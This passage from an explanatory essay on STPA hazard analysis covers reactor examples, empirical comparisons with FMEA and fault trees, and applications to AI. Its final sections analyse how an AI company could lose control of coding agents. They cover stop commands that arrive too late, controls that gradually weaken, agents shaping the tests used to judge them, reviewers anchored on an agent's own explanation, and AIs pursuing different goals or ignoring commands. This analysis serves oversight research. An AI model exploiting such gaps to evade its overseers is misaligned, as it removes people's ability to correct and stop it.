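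Reversing the entries one at a time can also produce requirements that do not fit together. Under Thomas's list, the computer must not open the catalyst valve before the water valve, but it may open the water valve up to X seconds after the catalyst valve. The allowance never applies if the computer obeys the prohibition. If the reaction needs a delay before cooling begins, the prohibition is wrong. Engineers would have to find out whether the delay is needed before writing the program.

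Thomas's formal version provides a check for a more serious problem. For a given command, let *G(C)* mean that giving it in context *C* is hazardous, *W(C)* that withholding it is hazardous, and *R(C)* that the controller is required to give it. A safe set of requirements has to satisfy both of these:

$$G(C) \Rightarrow \text{not } R(C)$$
$$W(C) \Rightarrow R(C)$$

If neither giving nor withholding the command is hazardous, the designers can choose either. If both are hazardous, no requirement for this controller can be safe, and a program can flag the conflict. Thomas's example is a fire on a moving train. Passengers may fall out if the controller opens the doors, but they are trapped with the fire if it does not. He suggests changing something other than the door controller, for instance by letting passengers escape into neighbouring carriages.

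The reactor could have a similar conflict. Suppose its condenser leaked water into the reactor and the chemicals reacted violently with water. Increasing the cooling would then feed the reaction, while leaving the cooling unchanged would let the reactor overheat. The engineers could not solve this by rewriting the computer's instructions. They would need another way to stop the reaction, or a condenser that could not leak into the reactor.

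### Step 4: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains either how an unsafe control action comes about or how a safe command fails to take effect. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, divide scenarios into four classes according to where the trouble lies in the control loop:

1. The controller has accurate feedback but still acts unsafely.
2. The feedback does not adequately show the state of the process.
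3. The controller gives the right command, but the process does not receive it.
4. The process receives the command but does not respond as it should.

The reactor accident belongs to class 1. The computer would have held the water at its initial flow even if the low-oil signal had been correct, because that was its instruction for any fault.

A wrong process model could cause a different accident in the same plant. Suppose the computer orders the catalyst valve to close at the end of a batch and records it as closed. Grit keeps the valve slightly open, and catalyst seeps into the reactor while the operators are filling it for the next batch. The computer does not open the water valve, because its process model shows no catalyst in the reactor. The catalyst valve has no position sensor, so the computer cannot correct the mistake. Leveson and Thomas say a common flaw is for a controller to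 assume that its earlier commands worked, especially when it has no feedback to check them.

Leveson and Thomas require a scenario to explain why information was missing or wrong, because otherwise engineers cannot correct the problem. A scenario that says only that the computer did not know about the catalyst is therefore incomplete. In this example, engineers could add a position sensor, or a second catalyst valve in case the first one leaks.

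The reactor could also overheat without any unsafe control action. Suppose a technician switches the water valve to manual control for a test and forgets to switch it back. On the next batch, the computer sends the command to open the water valve at the right moment and then adds the catalyst. The water valve stays closed because it is still under manual control, and the reactor gets no cooling. An analyst who stopped after step 3 would have missed this, because every command was correct. One remedy is to keep the catalyst valve closed until a flow meter confirms that water is flowing.

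Both scenarios describe a sequence of events in a particular situation. According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake in this step is to list single causes instead, such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power". This more or less turns the analysis back into FMEA, and the analyst can easily miss how several causes combine. To cover sabotage as well, the analyst only has to ask whether an attacker could cause the same events, for example by sending the computer false readings.

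### Where judgement enters, and when to stop

STPA is less mechanical than its four steps may suggest, because the analyst has to choose the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", and they advise drawing its boundary around the parts that the designers can at least partly control. Thomas's diagram of the reactor has the operator at the top, so it leaves out the people who told the programmers how the computer should respond to faults. If the analyst includes them as a controller, their instruction becomes a control action that can be unsafe, as the order to freeze every control was. The analysis can then lead to changes in how the company writes and reviews instructions, as well as in the software.

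The choice of controllers also affects what the analyst examines. If the diagram omits the maintenance technician, it contains no "switch to manual" command to put in the table. The analyst might still find the problem in step 4, when asking why the valve might not respond to the computer. Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom usually matter little, for a similar reason. An analyst who records a command as feedback, for example, will still ask in step 4 what happens if it is late or missing.

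The reactor analysis depends on how detailed the model is. A model in which the water valve can only be fully open or closed would miss the real accident, in which the valve was open but not far enough. Thomas's wrong-duration entry makes sense only because the valve takes time to open. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a simple model and adding detail later, but the analyst still has to decide which details to add.

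Steps 2 and 3 have a natural end once the diagram is fixed. It contains a finite number of controllers and commands, and the analyst considers each command under four headings. It is less clear when to stop writing loss scenarios. Grit held the catalyst valve open, but the analyst could also ask why there was grit in the pipe, why nobody had cleaned it, and why the maintenance budget was so small. In his 2012 report Thomas criticises fault trees for having no rule about when to stop, and says that people often stop when the causes are no longer obvious. Step 4 of STPA has much the same problem. Leveson and Thomas require an explanation of bad feedback, but they do not say how far back it must go, and several of their lists of causes end with "etc."

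The reason for requiring the explanation suggests that analysts should continue until somebody can change the design or the organisation to prevent the scenario. The engineers can fit a position sensor without knowing where the grit came from, but an analyst examining the company's maintenance would have to go further. Analysts cannot stop just because the remaining scenarios seem too unlikely, since STPA considers the worst case and does not estimate probabilities. They also have to return to the analysis when the design changes.

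### Who uses STPA

Leveson reports that STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, and that international standards exist for it. It is less common in the process industry, which includes chemical plants like the one in the reactor example, because many companies there use HAZOP.

ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024) recommends STPA as suitable for any type of aviation organisation. ICAO considers it mainly a tool for long-term planning by teams from several departments, and of no use for quick decisions during an emergency in flight. Very small organisations may not have enough staff for the analysis, so ICAO suggests that they carry it out together. ICAO also says that a growing number of established aerospace firms have tried and adopted STAMP but generally do not publicise this, so outsiders cannot easily judge how widely the industry uses STPA.

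ICAO lists among STPA's limitations that it does not measure risk, which some users see as a drawback, and that it may not accurately represent how front-line workers adapt to changing conditions. The guidance is inconsistent about complex behaviour. ICAO credits STPA with making it possible to model "complex, nonlinear, and emergent behaviours", but also lists as a disadvantage that STPA does not address the dynamic, non-linear behaviour of complex systems. Both statements are partly right. An analyst can use the control structure to identify a feedback loop that might be dangerous, but the diagram is not a simulation, so finding out whether two coupled processes will run out of control requires a separate calculation.

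Software companies have begun to use STPA for failures that may not injure anyone. At the STAMP workshop in March 2026, Thomas and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, demonstrated it on software outages. The controller in their example is a site reliability engineer, whose job is to keep an online service running. If a new version causes trouble, the engineer can order a rollback, which restores the previous version. The losses include lost revenue and customer trust as well as injury and death. The hazards include the service being unreachable and the service providing inaccurate data.

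Thomas and colleagues list contexts in which rolling back to the previous version is hazardous. That version may have a security flaw or be incompatible with the way the database is now organised. Not rolling back can also be hazardous, for example when the current version is corrupting data. Rollbacks happen in stages, so an engineer who stops one too soon leaves some customers on the faulty version.

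The loss scenarios cover all four classes. In the first, an engineer sees the errors but does not roll back, because the company's culture favours releasing new software quickly. In the second, the engineer does not see the errors because somebody has set up the monitoring incorrectly. In the third, the engineer orders a rollback, but a temporary freeze on changes to the service blocks it. In the fourth, the rollback system receives the order but does not carry it out, because another engineer has already made an emergency repair by hand. The system's safeguard against overwriting such repairs keeps the faulty version running.

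Thomas and colleagues report that one STPA analysis at Google took 26 hours of engineers' time and found seven critical flaws in a design that the company had already approved and was ready to release. They believe that correcting the flaws prevented a major outage for every user in one region. Unlike the recorded flaws and hours, the prevented outage is an estimate of what would have happened without the corrections.

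## What tests of the methods have found

At the start of their handbook, Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared STPA with fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and similar methods. In all of them, they say, STPA found every cause that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. They report that in some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause. They add that STPA was "much less costly". Their only reference is a footnote to talks at MIT's own workshops on the method.

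A method could find more causes but still miss some, or find all of them but take more effort, so each part of the claim needs its own evidence.

### An experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested fault trees, FMEA and STPA with 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart. They divided the students at random into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, but on a different system each time: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft collision warning system. Each method was used once on every system, so that an easy system could not favour one method. For each method, a group had two hours of training and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

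| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the different types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA was significantly more effective than both older methods but took significantly longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. They rated STPA as significantly more applicable to software than FMEA, although the paper's abstract reports no significant difference in applicability.

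The experiment supports the claim that STPA finds more, but contradicts the claim that it takes less time, at least for beginners. The extra time was arguably well spent, since STPA took 23 percent longer than FMEA but found a share of the requirements that was about 36 percent larger. The STPA groups also used nearly all of their two hours, so the deadline may have cut their lists short.

The experiment cannot show whether STPA found everything that the other methods found. The three shares in the first row add up to exactly 100 percent, which can happen only if no two methods ever produced the same requirement or if the researchers counted duplicates separately. In the first case STPA missed everything on the other lists, and in the second the score cannot be used to tell what it missed. The score also compares the lists only with each other, so a group could improve its result by adding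 unnecessary requirements. Each group handed in one joint list, so each method's average comes from only three lists.

### Comparisons on a single system

One published comparison, which appeared three months before the handbook, contradicts it. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. They use "hazard" more loosely than Leveson does, and include faults in single components. By their count, both methods found 13 of the hazards, STPA alone found another 9, and FMEA alone found another 8.

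Only STPA revealed that a false signal could make the car brake for no reason. But STPA missed that the car could fail to switch from automatic to manual braking, which only FMEA revealed. This is surprising, because STPA is supposed to examine interactions such as a handover between two controllers.

Even these counts depend on how finely each analyst divided the hazards. Two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards. In the researchers' own matching, 11 of the 22 STPA hazards, not 9, have no FMEA counterpart.

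One person carried out each analysis, so the study compares the analysts as well as the methods. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, while the STPA analyst had at most five in the field. A defender of STPA could also object that the analyst treated sensor signals, such as the one from the object detector, as control actions when they are feedback.

A more recent comparison supports the claim that STPA finds what the older methods find. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysed the backup cooling for the spent fuel pool at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The plant's existing FMEA listed 40 ways that 27 components could fail, and its study of human error listed four operator mistakes. STPA could identify all of them, and it described the operator mistakes in more detail. Koivisto nevertheless concluded that STPA offered "little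 benefit compared to the added analysis time". There was little chance of finding more in this system, since operators start the pump and open the valves themselves, without automatic control. The experts he spoke to thought the control diagram was the most useful part, because it combined information from many documents.

The handbook's claim about time and resources has better support in *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety* (Peper, 2017), an MIT master's thesis that Leveson co-supervised. An aerospace company was installing robots and large automated vehicles in a factory. One team used the method that the robot industry's standards body recommends, which lists every task and its hazards, then rates each hazard's severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily they can avoid it. The team listed 500 hazards in 53 tasks, which Peper estimates took about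 1,000 person-hours. Several months later, a second team, with as little overlap in members as possible, carried out an STPA in about 300 person-hours.

The first team listed unexpected movement as a cause more than 70 times. Its remedies included situational awareness and standing clear, and Peper asks how anyone can stand clear of something that moves unexpectedly. The STPA team looked for reasons a vehicle might hit someone. One reason was that workers who were behind schedule could switch off the vehicle's safety scanners, and the next operator would have no sign that they were off. The team proposed a warning light or tone.

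Peper sorted both teams' remedies by the usual order of preference in workplace safety:

| Type of remedy | Task-based method | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard from the design | 4% | 14% |
| Add an engineering control, such as a guard or automatic stop | 34% | 57% |
| Rely on training, procedures or warnings | 62% | 29% |

This is better evidence than a count of hazards, because it shows what the teams wanted to change. The difference in time is less convincing. The first team, which used the older method, averaged 12 people, who met for three eight-hour days. Two of them then completed the remaining half of the analysis in two more days, and nobody else asked for changes. That comes to about 320 person-hours, so the sessions Peper describes account for only a third of his total. The first team also kept everyone in one room, where most people were doing other work on laptops and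 phones, while the second relied mainly on one-to-one meetings. Better scheduling might have saved much of the time without a new method.

Other favourable cases come from systems that engineers had already analysed. In lecture slides, Kim cites an American missile defence system that had been analysed with the standard methods. Two people then spent three months on an STPA and found so many flaws that deployment was delayed six months for repairs. The flaws were evidently worth finding, but a fair comparison would need another pair of analysts to spend three months re-examining the system with FMEA.

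### Blind exercises for regulators

The handbook's claim about undisclosed accidents may be its most persuasive, because analysts cannot work backward from an accident they have not heard of. The slides in *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* mention one blind test. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, tried several methods on a reactor's coolant injection system.

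The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later sponsored a larger series of exercises, described in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021). Fifty-nine staff members took part in at least some of the sessions. In the workshops, the organisers randomly assigned people to groups of two to eight and gave them descriptions of two real nuclear plant systems. Each system contained flaws that professional teams had overlooked and that had led to at least one real event, but the groups did not know this. Every group found real flaws, and groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

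This shows that people with modest training can use STPA to find serious flaws that others have missed. It does not show that STPA is better than the older methods, because the organisers chose systems on which those methods had already failed. A fairer test would have given half the groups FMEA, or included systems in which an older method had caught something that an STPA team missed. Thomas also does not report how many of the groups' suspected flaws turned out to be harmless.

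The aviation exercises in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) have the same weakness. About 20 experts from the FAA took part, along with others from NASA, ICAO and the European and Brazilian regulators. They too found flaws that earlier teams had overlooked. Most of the other findings are opinions from surveys. For example, most participants believed that STPA would have been more reliable than current practice at catching the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation contributed to two fatal crashes. But they were surveyed years after the crashes, when everyone knew what to look for.

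Thomas and Van Houdt warn that STPA has limited success without trained people and an experienced facilitator. This is plausible and a fair objection to experiments on students. But STPA's defenders can also use it to explain away any bad result, unless they say before the test who counts as qualified.

### Whether analysts agree with each other

If two competent analysts apply the same method to the same system and list very different hazards, at least one of them has probably missed something. Researchers call a method reliable if it gives similar results when people repeat it, and valid if the results are correct. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

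Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, tested STPA and two other systems methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. They measured reliability by whether the same person got the same results on two occasions, and validity by how well the results matched a reference analysis. The scoring counted false alarms, meaning risks that were not in the reference analysis, as well as hits, so naming more risks did not automatically earn a better score. STPA identified the most risks of the three methods, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, and the methods did not differ significantly.

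A false alarm in such a test may be a real risk that the experts left out. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, asked experts to review the false alarms from a test of Net-HARMS and found that they might be credible. They also found that individuals did poorly but that pooling their results improved validity a great deal. A simple calculation shows why. If each analyst independently finds 40 percent of the risks, four analysts together find

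$$1 - 0.6^4 \approx 0.87$$

or 87 percent. The gain is smaller if they all tend to miss the same things, which is a reason to choose people from different professions. It also fits the NRC's experience with groups of four or more. The test did not involve STPA, but the arithmetic is the same for any method.

For accident investigation, the most striking figures come from the *Sewol*, a South Korean ferry that capsized in 2014. Jun, Goncalves Filho and Waterson (2019), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, compared two analyses that used STAMP with two that used Accimap, Rasmussen's method of drawing an accident's causes on a diagram with levels from the government down to the equipment. They measured how far the lists of causes overlapped:

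- The two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65 percent.
- The two Accimap analyses overlapped by 38 percent.
- The overlap between the methods was 8 percent.

The first two figures measure agreement between analysts, and each comes from a single pair of studies of one accident. STAMP probably did better because it gives analysts more structure, as Jun and colleagues suggest. But analysts who answer the same questions can agree and still be wrong.

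Jun and colleagues treat the 8 percent figure as a measure of validity, which is harder to justify. Agreement between methods would be some evidence that both were right, but disagreement does not show which one is wrong. Both could be correct about different causes, since an accident like this has many. The low figure does mean that the choice of method can largely determine which causes an investigator reports, so a single analysis may be incomplete.

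In a later experiment, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested whether the same person gets the same results twice when using CAST (the STAMP method for investigating accidents), Accimap or a newer method called AcciNet. Overall, the three methods did not differ significantly on this measure. In a companion study of validity, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, they concluded that people need more evidence before they can use such methods with confidence.

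Thomas has tried to make STPA less dependent on the analyst. In slides from March 2025, *Developing STPA Scenarios*, he presents a more formal way to do the last step, writing the loss scenarios. He wants it to help beginners who get stuck, reduce repetition, and give reviewers a way to find gaps. These aims suggest that the older instructions left too much to the individual. Independent researchers could test the procedure by using it in a repeat of the reliability experiments.

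### The dispute over probability

An STPA can produce hundreds of scenarios without indicating which are likely. Koivisto found this a problem at Loviisa, because the owners of an existing plant probably cannot deal with every scenario. Stirrup, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, complains in his slides *System Theoretic Process Analysis* (2016) that the results are hard to combine with risk ratings. He also objects that people promote STPA as superior to all other methods, judge comparisons by the number of causes found, and mainly compare it with fault trees and event trees rather than HAZOP. Yet he calls it an excellent technique for studying interfaces, and prefers to use it after a traditional analysis has defined the controls and the risks.

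Nuclear regulators rely heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, which uses fault trees and related models to estimate how likely a plant is to suffer core damage or release radioactive material. Leveson and Thomas object that these calculations wrongly assume that software and people fail at random.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose a plant can afford to prevent only one of two accidents. The first happens once in 100 years and kills one person, and the second happens once in a million years and kills 100. The expected deaths per year are

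$$\frac{1}{100} = 0.01 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.0001$$

so preventing the first accident saves 100 times as many lives, and a method that gives no likelihoods would hide this. But if the second estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000, that accident costs 0.1 lives a year and should come first. Errors this large are possible, as with the airliner batteries that malfunctioned twice in two weeks.

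Leveson and Thomas go too far if they mean that probabilities are never meaningful for software and people. An airline can count how often pilots make a particular mistake, and a company can count how often its software fails for its present customers. These rates are useful as long as conditions stay the same. Estimates are least trustworthy for a new design or a new use, because there are no counts to base them on. Numbers can also leave out details that an analyst needs. The Loviisa model has a single probability for operators failing to recognise that they need the backup cooling or failing to operate it, although the two mistakes call for different remedies.

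Rough ratings are not a safe substitute for probabilities. In their FMEA, Sulaman and colleagues rated severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplied the ratings to get a priority. Their lowest probability rating stands for 0.01 percent and their highest for 50 percent, so a fault with the highest rating is 5,000 times as likely as one with the lowest but gets only five times the weight. Their detectability scale also seems to be reversed, because it gives a fault a higher priority if existing checks are more likely to catch it. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but a mistake like that could reorder a whole list of priorities while the results still looked precise.

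The NRC staff who discussed STPA and probabilistic assessment after their exercises thought the two were complementary. They noted that probabilistic assessments of American plants had modelled software only very simply and that STPA seemed better at finding design flaws, though probabilistic assessment had found some in the past too. The NRC divides risk into what can go wrong, how bad the consequences are, and how likely it is. STPA mainly helps with the first, and a probability calculation can only include accidents that someone has thought of.

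The staff were more cautious about licence applications that relied mainly on STPA. They were especially concerned about a safety system with no backup of a different design, whose owner relied on STPA to show that it had found all the significant hazards. The NRC had no guidance for reviewing such an application and no criteria for judging whether the analysts were competent.

The American nuclear industry has proposed a way to combine the approaches. In NEI 20-07, engineers use probabilistic assessment to decide how much they must reduce a risk, and carry out the first three steps of STPA. They then write the loss scenarios, score how well the proposed controls deal with them, and compare the scores with a benchmark that is stricter when the required reduction is larger. Engineers can therefore focus their effort where failure would matter most, and they do not have to invent a failure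 rate for the software. The process still depends on whether a high score corresponds to a lower risk, which somebody would have to check against experience.

### From hazards found to accidents prevented

None of these studies measured whether STPA prevents accidents. A team may find a hazard that would never have caused an accident, or that ordinary testing would have caught later. It may also find a serious hazard and then fail to persuade anyone to fix it, as happened with the warnings at Texas City. A long list of hazards can do harm if engineers spend their time on trivial ones and overlook a serious one.

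Counts are also easy to inflate. One analyst might write "the operator does not open the valve", while another writes separate entries for a stuck valve, a flooded corridor and a wrong instruction. Koivisto noticed that his scenario count depended heavily on how readily he combined similar causes.

A direct test would randomly assign projects to STPA or an older method, give both groups the same amount of time, and count serious failures afterward. If 10 percent of projects normally had a serious failure in their first year and STPA halved that rate, the standard formula gives about 430 projects per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No aircraft manufacturer designs that many aircraft, and a test that counted crashes would need even more because crashes are far rarer than the failures assumed here.

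A large software company could come much closer, because it releases many services and outages are fairly common. The STPA at Google that found seven critical flaws in an approved design had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of them another 26 hours of ordinary review would have found. A second team could test this with little extra work by spending 26 hours on ordinary review of similar designs.

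## What hazard analyses of AI systems have found

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) took seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and asked what each one means for AI. Two of them are that a system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe, and that an operator's error usually has causes in the operator's surroundings. Dobbe illustrated the lessons with systems that had already done harm.

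In predictive policing, for example, police use a model to forecast crime. Engineers can adjust the model until its outputs pass a statistical fairness test, but officers still decide how to act on the forecasts, and their arrests become the data for the next version. If two neighbourhoods have equal crime but one gets 60 percent of the patrols, and arrests are proportional to patrols, then 60 percent of the recorded arrests will happen there. A model trained on those records will recommend sending 60 percent of the patrols there again. It predicts arrests perfectly, and nobody learns that the crime rates are equal. Testing the model on those records would not reveal the error, because it lies in the loop connecting forecasts, patrols and records.

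Dobbe also discusses a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Federal investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing the car's path, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. The vision system therefore did not fail in the sense safety engineers use. Dobbe concludes that Tesla needed to prevent long inattention, and either make crossing vehicles detectable or restrict Autopilot to places where missing one would not matter.

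Dobbe also applies the four conditions for control to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt and lost their homes. In his analysis, the authorities' process model left out what a false accusation would do to a family, so they had no constraint against making one and gave families no adequate way to contest one.

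These cases show that Leveson's concepts fit AI accidents, but Dobbe chose the cases after the harm was known. In the Tesla case, the investigators had identified the main organisational and design problems without STAMP. Dobbe warns that it would be naive to expect the methods to transfer easily, because AI is so flexible that process models and constraints are hard to write. He suggests that trying to write them could at least help people decide when not to use AI. Dobbe renewed the argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report, which is a large expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI.

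### A sepsis alarm, an insulin pump and an image generator

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, went further and carried out STPA on three AI systems:

- a simple statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies before they suspect it
- a program, under development in Canada, that learns by trial and error how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give each patient
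- image generators that artists use to sketch storyboards for videos

They analysed each system three times with different boundaries, which produced nine control diagrams. For the sepsis alarm, they looked separately at how the hospital's data were collected and processed, how the developers built the model, and how doctors used it.

One hazard of the sepsis alarm involves all three stages. The team preparing the data might choose input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion. For example, doctors order certain blood tests when they suspect sepsis. A model that used those orders would score well on old records and could meet its accuracy target, but it would be useless for early warning because the orders come only after doctors are suspicious.

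Another finding is that the alarm's role depends on the hospital's rules. The alarm is feedback to doctors if they are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm becomes a controller and the doctor part of what it controls. A false alarm is then more dangerous, even though the software is the same, because the doctor cannot overrule it.

All three case studies showed missing feedback between teams. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected earlier for other reasons, and the two groups may never speak. In the image generator case, an analyst responsible for preventing harm gave requirements to a product manager, who passed them to the data scientists. The diagram showed no feedback to the analyst on whether the finished dataset met the requirements.

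Rismani and colleagues found that STPA's steps needed few changes, and they turned their adaptations into a guideline called PHASE for people without safety training. They acknowledge that the language of control and feedback describes collaboration and social influence poorly, and that the analysts' values affect the result. Some of the losses they list, such as "loss of creativity", would be hard to turn into a constraint an engineer could test.

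The evidence behind the three analyses is uneven. For the image generators, the lead researcher interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. The sepsis analysis relied mainly on a published paper and a preliminary meeting with the developers. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had surveyed earlier attempts to extend STPA to machine learning because it was unclear how effective or general they were. The three analyses show that STPA can be used on AI systems, but none compared it with another method, so its effectiveness remains unclear.

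### Coding agents inside an AI company

AI companies use their own models as coding agents, which write software, run commands and change the company's code. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how a company could lose control of such agents. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm, even if they could do so later.

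Carlucci and colleagues had no inside access, so they modelled a generic company based on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about their safeguards, and on Californian and European law. They assumed that the company monitors its agents, restricts what they can do, and has people review their code, and asked what could still go wrong.

#### Responsibilities without an owner

Carlucci and colleagues first used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which engineers apply to a description of how a system is supposed to run. AI companies do not publish such a description, so the researchers wrote one from the public sources. They then drew up a table of 21 rows, each giving a controller, its control action, the process it controls and the feedback it receives. Together, the description and the table had about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

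The companies describe their monitoring and technical restrictions in some detail. They are much less specific about who sets policy, and four control actions had no named owner:

1. Deciding which sensitive internal resources a model may use, and keeping that policy up to date.
2. Assessing the risk of catastrophe from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires.
3. Pausing, restricting or replacing a model when confidence in it drops.
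4. Reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, for an imminent threat, 24 hours.

The sources also gave no feedback channel for any of these except incident reporting, where the incident itself is the feedback.

The companies describe technical safeguards that restrict an agent's access and commands, but not who writes the rules that these safeguards enforce. Code reviewers examine one change at a time, so a long series of small exceptions could pass review with nobody responsible for noticing how much they had loosened the rules in total.

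Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named executive can widen deployment, by letting staff use a model before its audit is complete, but that nobody has a matching power to narrow it. Their own table weakens this claim, because it says the same executive can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. Still, no named person has the job of pulling back a model already in use when confidence in it falls. The table also lists no feedback for either of the executive's decisions, so it is unclear how the executive would learn that one had been a mistake.

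All of these gaps are in public documents, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that the companies may have assigned the responsibilities internally without saying so. The analysis also combines several companies into one, so one company's document can fill a gap in another's. The figure of 50 is therefore not an estimate of how many gaps any real company has.

#### A stop command that comes too late

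For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues used a simpler model with three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the agent. The engineer and the safety team control the agent, and the agent controls the company's code. They highlight the unsafe control action in which the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful.

They give two main reasons why this could happen. The team may recognise the danger but need approval before acting, or the warning may sit in a queue. Stopping the agent may also be useless if automated systems have already put its code to use. None of this requires a broken part or a mistaken judgement. The company is safe from this hazard only if

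$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where each *t* on the left is the time taken by one stage of the response, and the *t* on the right is the time until the harm occurs.

According to the public sources, human review begins about 30 minutes after an agent finishes its work. Suppose the team then needs 10 minutes to decide, stopping the agent is instantaneous, and the agent's code goes into service 20 minutes after the work is finished. The stop command then arrives 20 minutes too late. Reviewing sooner might help, and holding the code back for an hour would, but a faster stop button would not.

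Carlucci and colleagues write three levels of constraints for each hazard, to prevent it, correct it and repair the damage. For the hazard of delayed oversight, the company must be able to detect and stop dangerous actions before they take effect. If it cannot, it must slow the agent down or hold its output. If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the agent and audit everything the agent did while oversight was too slow.

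The analysis traces the late stop command to a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's abilities, although its list of hazards includes one that fits better, an agent that works faster than people can respond. It also traces the needless stopping of a well-behaved agent to the same mismatch, but the connection is unclear. A language model generated about 250 candidate loss scenarios, and a second instance of the model sorted them into 35 general types. The researchers reviewed the output but advise readers to treat the types as candidates, not as a complete list.

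#### How working controls decline

The third method was FRAM, Hollnagel's technique for tracing how ordinary variations in performance combine. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop its default assumption that machines vary little, because AI agents behave less consistently than that. They describe four ways controls could weaken without anything failing.

In the broadest of them, several controls gradually weaken together. The same policies govern the developers, the agents, the code reviewers and the monitoring. Over several months, staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that have never found anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster. If four independent checks each miss 10 percent of problems, one problem in 10,000 gets past all of them. If each check's miss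 rate triples to 30 percent, 81 in 10,000 get past, an 81-fold increase.

Installing a more capable model can immediately create a gap in a company's monitoring, because the monitoring is still calibrated to the old model. The Ariane 5 rocket had the same kind of mismatch when it flew with its predecessor's software.

Agents can also influence the standards people use to judge them. An agent writes code and tests, the company adopts them, and the agent reads them as background for its next task. After many rounds, the tests and documentation reflect the agent's habits, and a mistake it makes regularly may come to look normal.

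In the last pattern, the reviewer receives the agent's code together with the agent's explanation of it. Carlucci and colleagues expect that the reviewer will check whether the code matches the explanation instead of forming an independent view. They think this would affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones, so giving people more time would not solve it. The monitoring may not correct the reviewer either, because it runs after the agent has finished and its result may arrive after the code has been accepted.

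All four patterns are plausible, and Carlucci and colleagues rejected two others, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it was only ordinary software quality control. But FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, and the analysis used only descriptions of how they are supposed to work. FRAM also rests on the assumption that everyone is trying to do the job, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its overseers.

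Carlucci and colleagues say that testing the model alone would not have produced their findings. This is true almost by definition, since a missing job description is not a property of a model. A harder test would be to ask whether an experienced auditor with the same documents and hours would have found the missing owners without systems theory.

### Causes of lost control for each part of the loop

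Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, tried to make a list that analysts could reuse for many AI systems. They considered a simple loop in which people control a system that contains an AI, and asked what could go wrong in each part because of the AI. These are some of their answers:

| Part of the loop | Causes of lost control |
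|---|---|
| The rules the controllers follow | Regulation is missing or out of date; the organisation depends on the AI too much to switch it off; it relaxes its rules after a lucky period without accidents; people react too slowly |
| The controllers' process model | People overestimate or underestimate the AI's abilities; its goals differ from those they assume; an update or a new environment changes its behaviour |
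| The system containing the AI | The AI pursues only some of its intended goals, ranks them wrongly or has different ones, and does not carry out a command |
| Commands and feedback | They are missing, wrong or late |

The list includes people underestimating an AI's capabilities, which may lead them to give it safeguards that are too weak, and overestimating them, which may lead them to rely on it for work it cannot do. It also includes an AI that ignores a command because obeying would create a hazard. In that case the controller's process model is wrong, and a system that always obeyed would be less safe.

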